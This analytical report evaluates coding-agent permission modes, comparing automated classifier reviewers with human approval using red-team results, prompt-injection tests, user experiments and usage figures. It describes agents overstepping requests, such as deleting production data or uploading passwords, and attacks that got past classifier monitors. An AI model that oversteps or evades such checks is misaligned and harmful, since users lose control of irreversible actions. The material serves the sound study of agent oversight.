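Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared the successful attacks with Anthropic, which changed the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both groups of attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

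The unseen attacks are the better measure of whether the changes generalize. On these, the new classifier caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old classifier also missed 12% of this group, the new one would miss close to 8%. That is a substantial improvement, but a classifier can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything, and Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false alarms.

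Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the project as a pilot to develop Apollo's methods for testing monitors. Apollo also has a commercial interest in this area, as it is building a monitoring tool for coding agents, according to its *From Research to Product*. It is unclear which way this would bias the result, because Apollo gains both from finding weaknesses in a rival product and from keeping Anthropic as a client.

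### The prompt-injection comparison

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to compare Claude Code with Codex as of 17 July. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which it had kept from Anthropic, ten times each, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm, such as a data leak or financial fraud.

| Product and model | Middle option | Bypass mode |
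|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% of attacks succeeded | 0.09% on average |
| Codex: GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The 0% result, which attracted the most attention, is mostly due to the Claude models themselves. They resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer (right-hand column), so auto mode had very little left to stop. In Codex, 69% fewer attacks succeeded under Auto-review than under Full Access, which removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. The test therefore gives stronger evidence that the middle option reduced harm in Codex than in Claude Code, even though Claude Code had the better overall result.

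Auto mode may matter more against other attacks. In browser tests from Anthropic's own report on Opus 5, attacks had a success rate of 3.7% without auto mode's protections and 0% with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

Several details of the Trajectory Labs setup limit the comparison between companies. Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, so the test left out the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its highest reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before the results came out. Each scenario ran ten times, so the 720 attempts are not independent. With no successes in 72 distinct scenarios, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be as high as about 4%.

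Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who can practice on the current version may do better. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant approval by hand, but asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection result. Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) relayed a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that an attack on auto mode worked 80% of the time. That rate is for one carefully developed attack, so it doesn't contradict the 0% rate across 72 older ones, but it does mean the 0% can't be treated as a general property of auto mode.

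### Why false alarms affect the choice of setting

People who use bypass mode have usually decided that they don't want interruptions. If the middle option keeps blocking harmless work, they can return to bypass mode, which catches nothing. A reviewer that misses fewer harmful actions can therefore lead to more harm overall if it also blocks more harmless ones.

Anthropic's results for its two stages can be used to estimate when this would happen. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The two stages together missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. Suppose Anthropic had released only the stricter first stage and a share *x* of its users had switched to bypass mode. Average misses across all these users would be 6.6 + 93.4*x* percent. That exceeds 17% once *x* is above about 11%, so the more lenient two-stage version is safer if the stricter one would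 drive away more than that share of users.

The same reviewer can block harmless actions much more often in some jobs than in others. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session reaches the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 harmless actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* reports a rate of 31.9%, which would bring a session to the limit after about 63. Someone who writes ordinary application code may hardly ever see a block, while an engineer who manages servers could be back to answering prompts within an hour, and that engineer's mistakes are likely to do more damage.

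Even a low false alarm rate can lead users to distrust an automated reviewer. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the March error rates, the classifier would block about eight of them, along with 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. False alarms also make counts of blocks from real use hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and offers this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of 26-action sessions would include a block even if none of the actions were dangerous.

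Users don't notice every false alarm, however. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to a single retry, because the agent finds another way to do the task. How often a block stops the work may matter more, and Codex looks very good on that measure, with three stops in 10,000 actions.

Developers may also be able to reduce both misses and false alarms by giving the reviewing model examples of what each rule covers. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested models with and without such examples on 2,643 actions. For one model, adding the examples cut misses from 10.7% to 1.8% and false alarms from 30.6% to 4.8%. The actions were synthetic, and Beno works for a company that sells approval software, but the result still suggests that some false alarms come from vague rules, which are easier to fix than the reviewing model.

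None of these tests measured how many false alarms users tolerate before they switch to bypass mode. The 11% threshold shows how many users would have to switch for the switching to matter, but it doesn't predict how many would.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

An average of the published rates would have no clear meaning, because they count different things.

| Test | What the failure rate counts | Failures | False alarms |
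|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 17% | 0.4%, on separate real traffic |
| OpenAI, synthetic overeager actions | Dangerous requests approved | 9.7% | 0.9%, on separate real traffic |
| *Measuring the Permission Gate* | Dangerous actions allowed | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The same, reviewed actions only | Dangerous actions allowed | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Wu and colleagues, 682 tasks | Tasks that ended in harm | 14.8% | – |
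| Wu and colleagues, 102 tasks | Tasks that ended in harm | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Apollo Research, after the fixes | Synthetic attacks allowed | 7% | – |
| Trajectory Labs, Claude Code | Attacks that succeeded | 0% | – |
| Trajectory Labs, Codex | Attacks that succeeded | 5.83% | – |

For example, the 14.8% from Wu and colleagues reflects a much weaker safeguard than Anthropic's 17%, even though it is slightly lower. Anthropic's figure is a share of actions already known to be dangerous, all of which would have run in bypass mode. In Wu and colleagues' test, only 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without an approval step, compared with 14.8% in auto mode, so auto mode left about three quarters of the harm in place.

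The break-even calculation needs the ratio of harm under the middle option to harm in bypass mode. That ratio was about 75% on Wu and colleagues' larger set and about 31% for Codex in the Trajectory Labs test. If a careful manual reviewer lets through 5%, then at 75%, nearly three sessions would have to leave bypass to make up for one that leaves manual review. At 31%, one session leaving bypass makes up for between two and three that leave manual review. Neither ratio is a good general estimate, since one comes from substitute models and the other from prompt injections alone.

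A realistic overall miss rate would weight each kind of dangerous action by how often it occurs, but none of these tests measured those frequencies. If 90% of dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's 52 cases and 10% resembled the ambiguous requests, auto mode would miss about 23%. With an even split, it would miss 49%.

The developers' tests are also hard for outsiders to repeat. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this kind of review, notes that neither company has released an open test set based on real incidents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) objects that developers' own tests cover one agent on a closed set of cases. The March figures come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude Code now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and outsiders can't rerun the 52 cases to find out whether the miss rate has fallen from 17%.

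Miss rates for single actions also leave out what the agent does next. If an agent tried a new version of a dangerous action after each block, up to three attempts in total, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that one would run would be 43%. The real figure is probably lower, because the agent is instructed not to work around a block and the classifier is likely to label similar actions the same way. To measure it, testers would have to let the agent continue after each block and count how often the harm eventually happened, as Wu and colleagues did with whole tasks.

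## Experiments on people who approve agent actions

The break-even calculation assumed that careful reviewers miss 5% of dangerous actions, but every group in the experiments so far has missed far more. Participants approved between 24% and 86% of unsafe requests, and much of that variation comes from how the experimenters set up the task.

### Anthropic's 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. All of them reviewed the agent's actions by hand. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior counted. Partway through each session, the organizers changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic then scored auto mode on the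 same commands.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so we can calculate the rest of the table.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked everything that auto mode allowed, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, which is the strongest evidence here against manual review. This result also gives little support to Wang and colleagues' argument that only the user knows what the user meant. But the projects didn't belong to the testers, so they had no private intentions for the classifier to misjudge.

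Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce a decline like this, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it assigned the timing at random, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start.

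Fatigue within a session also explains little of the overall failure. If every tester had done as well as the early ones, 83% of the dangerous commands would still have got through. Some testers may already have been in the habit of approving after months of using similar tools. If so, showing fewer prompts would not alone make them careful quickly.

### How much weight the 13.6% can bear

People probably catch more dangerous commands at work than they did in this experiment, where they had nothing of their own to lose and questioning a prompt only delayed the task Anthropic was paying them to do. Their level of experience is also unclear, because they are "paid professional testers" in Anthropic's text but "paid developers" in the chart caption that Willison reproduces. Still, auto mode would do better even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects. They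 would then catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's share.

A more serious limitation is that the commands were obviously dangerous, which suits a classifier that works from a list of forbidden actions. The same classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it reviewed on the ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and nobody has tested people on those requests. So the study is good evidence about obviously destructive commands but weak evidence about actions such as cancelling a colleague's job by mistake.

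Anthropic also had a strong interest in the outcome, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The outside vendor's role makes a miscount less likely, but the choice of commands could still have favored auto mode, and Anthropic's account doesn't list the commands. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate for either side, which matters because a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%.

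Because each tester was given only one planted command, the study can't separate careful people from lucky ones. Perhaps 13.6% of the testers read everything and the rest read nothing, or perhaps every tester notices about one dangerous command in seven. Some people would lose protection by switching to auto mode in the first case, but nobody would in the second. The earlier calculation, in which switching raises average harm only if more than about 85% of the switchers are careful, depends on which case is closer to the truth. Researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly to find out.

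### Yan's simulated day

People did much better in an experiment that gave each participant seven chances to stop an unwanted action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 American adults, none in the software industry, supervised an assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

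One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing whether the assistant should go ahead, ask first or never act when an action involved spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something or reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Own rules |
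|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for the particular actions and their order, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited extra participants for the rules group only, which weakened the randomization. In the original randomized sample, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

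Yan's model flagged all seven overreaching actions but left the decision to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The 53.9% therefore reflects the participants' decisions and doesn't measure automated review of the kind in Claude Code. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven, along with three of the 11 actions that the user needed. Users could also approve overreaching actions under any middle option that returns flagged actions to them, as Cursor's Auto-review sometimes does.

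This group also answered 10 prompts instead of 18 and knew that the assistant asked only when it was unsure. They refused slightly less of the overreach, although the difference may be due to chance. If fewer prompts made people read more carefully, they should have refused more.

### Rules that postponed the decision

User-written rules, the closest equivalent in Yan's experiment to a coding agent's allow rules, failed mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 let the assistant go ahead. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". None of the day's tasks required that information, but participants couldn't have known this when they set the rules.

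The "ask" rules sent 199 overreaching actions to participants for approval, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically, so a person had explicitly approved about 90% of the overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The approvals included 24 of the 56 overreaching actions for which the participant had answered "never" to a pre-task question about the same kind of act.

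It is unclear why these people approved so much more readily than the others. Selection explains part of the difference, since anyone who set a category to "never" saw no prompts for it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But selection can't explain all of it, because even counting everything the "never" rules blocked, 60% of the overreach went ahead, against 40% in the group asked to approve each action. People who had written rules may have assumed that the rules were already protecting them. That would be a form of risk compensation, and a worrying one for middle options, but Yan didn't collect participants' reasons and doesn't claim to have found the cause. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

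The popularity of "ask" fits the compromise effect, since it was the middle of three choices. But the experiment can't show that its position made it popular, because no participants saw a version with only two choices. Developers seem to use rules differently from Yan's participants. The participants left too much undecided, whereas OpenAI found employees who had allowed every Python command in advance. Developers usually write an allow rule to stop a prompt that has already become annoying, and Yan's participants hadn't yet seen a prompt.

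### Why people did better in one study than in the other

Yan's participants blocked 59.6% of overreach when every action needed their approval, although none of them worked in software. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because a sensible person might welcome some of what Yan counted as overreach. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post about the trip. Excluding the airport call raises the group's block rate to 68%, which widens the gap with Anthropic's testers.

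The most important difference between the studies is probably how often participants had something to refuse. Yan's study had seven such prompts out of 18, while Anthropic's had one in a session that could run past 50 prompts. People who have found nothing wrong in dozens of prompts stop expecting to find anything.

Yan also made participants wary before the task. They answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five of these described acts the user hadn't asked for, including most of those the assistant later attempted. The instructions then compared the job to supervising a new assistant. Participants only had to review, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding work that each prompt interrupted.

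The wording of a request may matter more than the expertise of the person approving it. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", but a shell command can confuse a professional who is reading quickly. Session length mattered too, since Yan's study took about 11 minutes, but Anthropic's testers did badly even early in their sessions. Stakes are a weak explanation because neither study put anything real at risk. At most, participants may have found it easier to imagine losing their own money or privacy than damaging a stranger's code.

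*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the information in an approval prompt affects people's decisions. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, and only the content of the prompt varied between groups. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Approval fell to 43.3% when the prompt gave the action's exact details, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps. A fourth version added a sentence explaining the combined consequence, for example that an attachment contained raw invoice data the user had wanted to keep private. People then approved 24.2%, although with 20 people per version, the improvement over the third version may be due to chance.

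| Experiment | Share of requests that were unsafe | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One planted prompt per session | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 40.3% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest version | 50% | 24.2% | 14.2% |

Participants shown an ordinary prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests, even though sessions were short, these requests were common and participants had nothing else to do. Better prompts helped a lot but raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds. At that speed, 50 prompts would take almost half an hour, and few developers would spend that long on commands that are nearly all harmless. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

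These results narrow the break-even estimate but don't settle it. If manual reviewers miss 40%, as in Yan's study, switching to an automated reviewer that misses 17% reduces harm. If the automated reviewer instead misses 81%, as it did on the ambiguous requests, about two sessions would have to leave bypass mode to offset each one that left manual review, compared with four in the earlier calculation, which assumed that manual reviewers miss only 5%.

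### Whether expertise protects people

Related experiments give some reason to doubt that a senior engineer would do far better than these participants. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyze data with a coding agent. For each of four analytical choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. The specialists went along with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them let the agent settle the question, though this wasn't a mistake, since either option was defensible. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), few people noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them, and technical experts did no better than anyone else.

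Reviewing finished work, as acceptEdits users do, is also hard. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect. They readily noticed defects that made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident.

None of these three experiments tested permission prompts. An engineer who knows which server holds customer data has an advantage over any laboratory participant, but nobody has measured how large that advantage is.

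### Earlier research on warnings

Researchers had found similar behavior long before coding agents existed. Böhme and Köpsell's field experiment on consent dialogs (2010) showed that people accept a dialog with little thought when it resembles familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Other work found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly, an effect psychologists call habituation.

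In a large field study of browser security warnings, Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design, which suggests that people don't simply ignore warnings. Hossain and colleagues' results are consistent with this. But browser security warnings are fairly rare, while a coding agent may ask for approval dozens of times a day, nearly always for something harmless. It is very hard to stay attentive to such requests, so good results from browsers may not carry over to agents.

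A better interface can also increase confidence without improving decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt surer of their judgments, but those judgments weren't meaningfully more accurate.

Nobody has yet measured in detail how quickly reviewers of agent actions tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer's fatigue, but only in simulation, and leaves a study of real reviewers to future work. Anthropic's figures of 17% and 5% are useful, but two figures from different groups of people don't show when attention starts to fail or whether a break restores it.

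### A few checkpoints in place of constant prompts

A middle setting could ask the person less often and at better moments instead of handing decisions to a second model. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for choosing those moments. The method places checkpoints where they minimize the total expected time, which it calculates from the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time a person needs to check the work, find an error and have the agent redo the later steps.

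One of the tasks was an image edit of 12 steps. The agent had a 91% chance of getting each step right, so its chance of a perfect result was 0.91 to the twelfth power, or about 32%. A person who checks only the final result will usually find a mistake and then have to search the whole history for it. A checkpoint halfway through takes a few seconds and can keep the agent from building six more steps on an early error.

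In a test of the method, 48 people tried both these checkpoints and a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54% less time with checkpoints, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. Checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the agent made its mistake early, but made the task 4.5% slower when the mistake came late. Every run in the time comparison contained an error, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent and could slow the work down.

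Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the choice a bypass user faces, because the alternative was an agent that ran unattended until it finished. Most people who had tried both wanted some interruptions. But the interruptions saved them time, whereas a safety prompt usually slows users down and prevents a harm they may never see. The experiment also didn't include dangerous actions. Its method assumes that people can repair a mistake by redoing the work, which is true of a badly edited image but not of a leaked password.

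Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare their checkpoints with a prompt before every action, so we can't tell from their result whether switching to checkpoints would make careful reviewers safer or less safe.

### No trial of the choice itself

These experiments measure how well people review agent actions in a mode the researchers chose for them. Yan's participants could not switch groups. All of Anthropic's testers used manual review, so that study could not show whether people give an agent longer or riskier jobs once they switch to auto mode and the prompts stop. Zhou and colleagues asked people which format they preferred, but only after a session of about 15 minutes, and never let them choose a setting for their own work.

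In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues wrote in October that no study had examined how developers understand individual permission requests from coding agents and decide whether to approve them. Anthropic had recorded whether testers approved a command, but not what they thought it would do.

No published trial appears to have offered a middle option to a random subset of users and then counted how many in each group left bypass mode. Such a trial would need only about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of users in bypass mode from 25% to 20%. Anthropic could have made this comparison with its ordinary usage records if it had admitted customers to auto mode in random order during the months of its research preview.

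## Usage data from coding agents

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor can see which permission modes people use, so their records could show whether bypass users moved to the middle option when it became available. The companies have published only scattered figures, mostly from single dates, and none tracks the same users from one mode to another. The clearest finding is that many users had already stopped approving actions by hand before auto mode was released.

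### Autonomy before auto mode

In February 2026, a month before auto mode launched, Anthropic published a study of how much independence people give Claude Code. New users fully auto-approved about 20% of their sessions, meaning those sessions ran without any manual approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share was above 40% among users with about 750 sessions, according to the trade site Blockchain News. A session can run without manual approval either in bypass mode or when a user's allow rules cover everything the agent tries to do, so the 40% is not the share of sessions run in bypass mode.

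Anthropic sees the rise mainly as trust building steadily. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026, reposted by The Greek Courier) adds that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have been adjusting the tool to suit preferences they already had.

Some of the rise may also occur because people who auto-approve are more likely to become heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February was averaging more than four a day. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 10 of the first group and 15 of the second become such heavy users, the auto-approval share is 20% among new users but 40% among heavy users. But if individuals did start to auto-approve more with experience, bypass use could have kept rising after the launch even if auto mode made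 it rise less than it otherwise would have.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. People who stop approving each action may be watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. This works well when the agent has misunderstood a bug, but if it uploads a password, the upload can finish before anyone reacts.

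Users who kept permission prompts on had often removed the important ones. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories and looked for allow rules, which let the agent run commands without a prompt. These rules covered all Python commands in 14.5% of the files, all Node.js commands in 14.4% and all `rm` commands, which delete files, in 22.2%. Only 1.1% of the files contained a rule that forbade anything. Developers normally keep these files out of shared repositories, so the sample may overrepresent careless users. It also leaves out people who never saved a rule.

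A developer with one of the Python rules would gain protection by switching to auto mode, which suspends rules that allow arbitrary code. As Anthropic describes it, the suspension doesn't seem to cover a rule that allows every `rm` command, so deletions could still skip the classifier.

### The June 2026 snapshot

The only published figure for how often users bypass permission checks in any of the three products comes from June 2026, about three months after auto mode launched. Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode. It also reported that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

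A quarter of sessions still had no checks after three months, but this doesn't show that auto mode failed, because Anthropic has published no earlier figure on the same measure. If the share was 35% in March, auto mode may have been a great success. If it was 15%, use of bypass mode was growing quickly despite the alternative. The February study doesn't provide the missing figure because it counted all sessions without manual approval, regardless of how the user had avoided it.

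Many users also couldn't have chosen auto mode for much of this period. According to an April copy of Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode required a Team, Enterprise or API plan and one of two recent models. It didn't become generally available until July. The 25% therefore probably includes both people who rejected auto mode and people who were never offered it.

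Some of the bypass sessions were also presumably in containers or virtual machines, where Anthropic considers bypass mode acceptable, but it hasn't published how many. The figure doesn't give the share of *people* who use bypass mode, either. If 10% of users worked only in bypass mode and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for 25% of sessions.

The 25% is still useful for the break-even calculation because it is well above the roughly 13% at which proportional substitution starts to reduce harm even if every manual reviewer is careful. If the other 75% of sessions were all in manual review, and moving out of an isolated machine made no difference to harm, proportional substitution would still reduce harm unless more than about 57% of bypass sessions were isolated.

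The 62% figure is much less informative. It puts someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a harmless test command in the same category as someone who runs every session in bypass mode. It also includes everyone who has ever done these things, so it would stay high even if every bypass user had since switched to auto mode.

The allow-rule figure has a similar problem, because auto mode leaves the settings file unchanged and the rules apply again when the user returns to another mode. But people mostly write allow rules to stop prompts, so the figure's growth suggests that many users were still getting prompts that annoyed them and were stopping them in a riskier way than auto mode would have. We would expect this if most of them couldn't yet use auto mode.

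Anthropic adds that 5% had a rule allowing any shell command and another 43% had rules for programs such as Python that allow nearly as much. If these are shares of all active command-line users, as the wording suggests, then almost everyone who had written a shell rule had written a dangerously broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers only, about 24% of users had written such a rule. The calculation above counted the other 75% of sessions as manual review, so on either reading it greatly overstates how much users reviewed.

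### What approval rates show about attention

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic argues that such a high rate suggests many people click by reflex.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that people approve prompts without reading them. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of prompts, which is barely different from the 100% approved by someone who reads nothing. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, according to Trębacz and colleagues, and nobody takes this as proof that it fails to check them. The experiment with planted commands is much better evidence that people miss dangerous actions, because the experimenters knew which prompts people should have refused.

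As approvals rose from 93% to 97%, refusals fell from seven in 100 prompts to three. If auto mode had mainly attracted people who approved everything, the remaining manual reviewers should have refused more often. The fall therefore suggests, but only weakly, that careful reviewers were leaving manual review too, because better models could also have proposed fewer bad commands and the user base changed a great deal over those months.

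Users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presented for approval. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost 18,000 real coding sessions, found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back on the agent's work in another 45.7%, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure. These developers had agreed to have their sessions logged publicly, so they aren't typical, but they clearly weren't accepting everything the agent did.

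Rejecting a plan usually takes little effort and improves the result, whereas refusing a command often just delays it. A plan can also be wrong for many reasons unrelated to safety. The contrast shows that users will say no when they have an opinion about the work, but not how many of the commands they approved were harmful.

### Who switched, according to the companies

In April, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that Auto-review mode accounted for most of the tokens used in the Codex desktop app inside OpenAI, and that its share was growing. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so counting them gives extra weight to people who run long jobs. If 30 employees in Auto-review each used three million tokens and 70 in other modes each used one million, Auto-review would account for 56% of tokens but only 30% of people.

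OpenAI also hasn't published which mode those employees used before, how many tokens still came from Full Access, or how many users had switched to Full Access out of frustration.

Use at Anthropic is even higher. At a public event this summer, two members of the Claude Code team told Willison that "almost every single person" at the company uses auto mode. But auto mode is the default there, and these employees work alongside the people who built the classifier, so their use is poor evidence about whether skeptical users elsewhere who bypass permissions would switch.

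Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode include at least one interruption, and that some of its enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. These figures can't be compared to measure the improvement, because the first is a share of chats and the second is a share of actions. Fewer interruptions give users one less reason to use bypass mode, but they appeal just as much to users who have been reading the prompts.

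One way Cursor users can switch to Auto-review is through a checkbox on the approval prompt, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Run mode not respected*. Users in Run Everything never see that prompt, so everyone who switches this way comes from a stricter mode.

The most detailed accounts of individual switches to auto mode come from three customers that Anthropic chose to feature. Anthropic writes that Gusto, the payroll software company, adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks entirely. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes Chad Kunsman, a Gusto cloud engineer who wanted the speed of bypass mode without the danger of prompt injection and considers auto mode the better choice. Both accounts are consistent with auto mode drawing users away from bypass mode, but neither gives the number of engineers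 who had been using bypass mode.

At the other two companies, auto mode mostly replaced human approval and allow rules, unless employees were secretly using bypass mode. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, says its engineers hated the prompts, but it considered bypass mode too dangerous to permit. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, had started building a replacement that used a small model to approve routine actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says it had been maintaining lists of approved commands by hand.

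Zhou still returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's code for him, and Kunsman checks every tool call when working on production infrastructure. If many careful reviewers likewise keep manual review for the sessions where a miss would do the most damage, their switch to auto mode adds less risk than the break-even calculation assumes.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity score of 0 meant something fully reversible in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A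 7 meant damage as serious as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

Anthropic found harm of severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. Manual sessions had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested. Unlike the experiments, this comparison involves real projects and users with something to lose.

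But people chose their own modes, and the choice probably depended on how dangerous the work was. Kunsman switches to manual checks when a mistake could damage production systems, and Anthropic recommends that everyone do the same. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if manual review were the better safeguard. Differences between models could also matter, because auto mode initially ran only on recent models, while manual sessions could include older and less reliable ones.

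The result also depends on how often the pipeline flags each kind of session. Auto mode would look worse overall if its sessions were flagged more than 2.6 times as often, which could happen if the pipeline tended to flag longer sessions. Anthropic hasn't published the flag rates or the number of sessions in each group, so readers can't correct for this or calculate a margin of error.

Some of the bias may also work against auto mode, because its sessions probably contain more actions on average and so have more chances to do harm. Even so, a smaller share of flagged sessions did harm in auto mode than under manual review. This is modest evidence that auto mode is at least as safe as manual review in ordinary use. The gap is much smaller than in the experiment with planted commands, where people missed about eight times as many dangerous actions as auto mode did.

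Anthropic reported no figure for bypass sessions, which would have shown how much serious harm occurs when no person or automated system reviews the agent's actions. Without it, the comparison is relevant only to people who switch away from manual review.

### Longer runs and more work

Vorwerck says that in auto mode Claude works "9x longer between interruptions" than under the previous default. This measures the time between pauses, but it is often repeated as a claim that auto mode lets Claude run nine times longer. If an agent used to stop every five minutes and now stops every 45, the time between pauses has grown ninefold even if the agent does the same work.

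That distinction matters for the volume effect because dangerous attempts by habitual approvers' agents would have to multiply by about 7.9 to cancel the benefit of auto mode, so a true ninefold increase in work could make these users worse off. In a similar claim from OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues write that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often under Auto-review. Their snapshot shows three stops instead of 720 for the same 10,000 actions, so the number of stops fell while the amount of work stayed constant.

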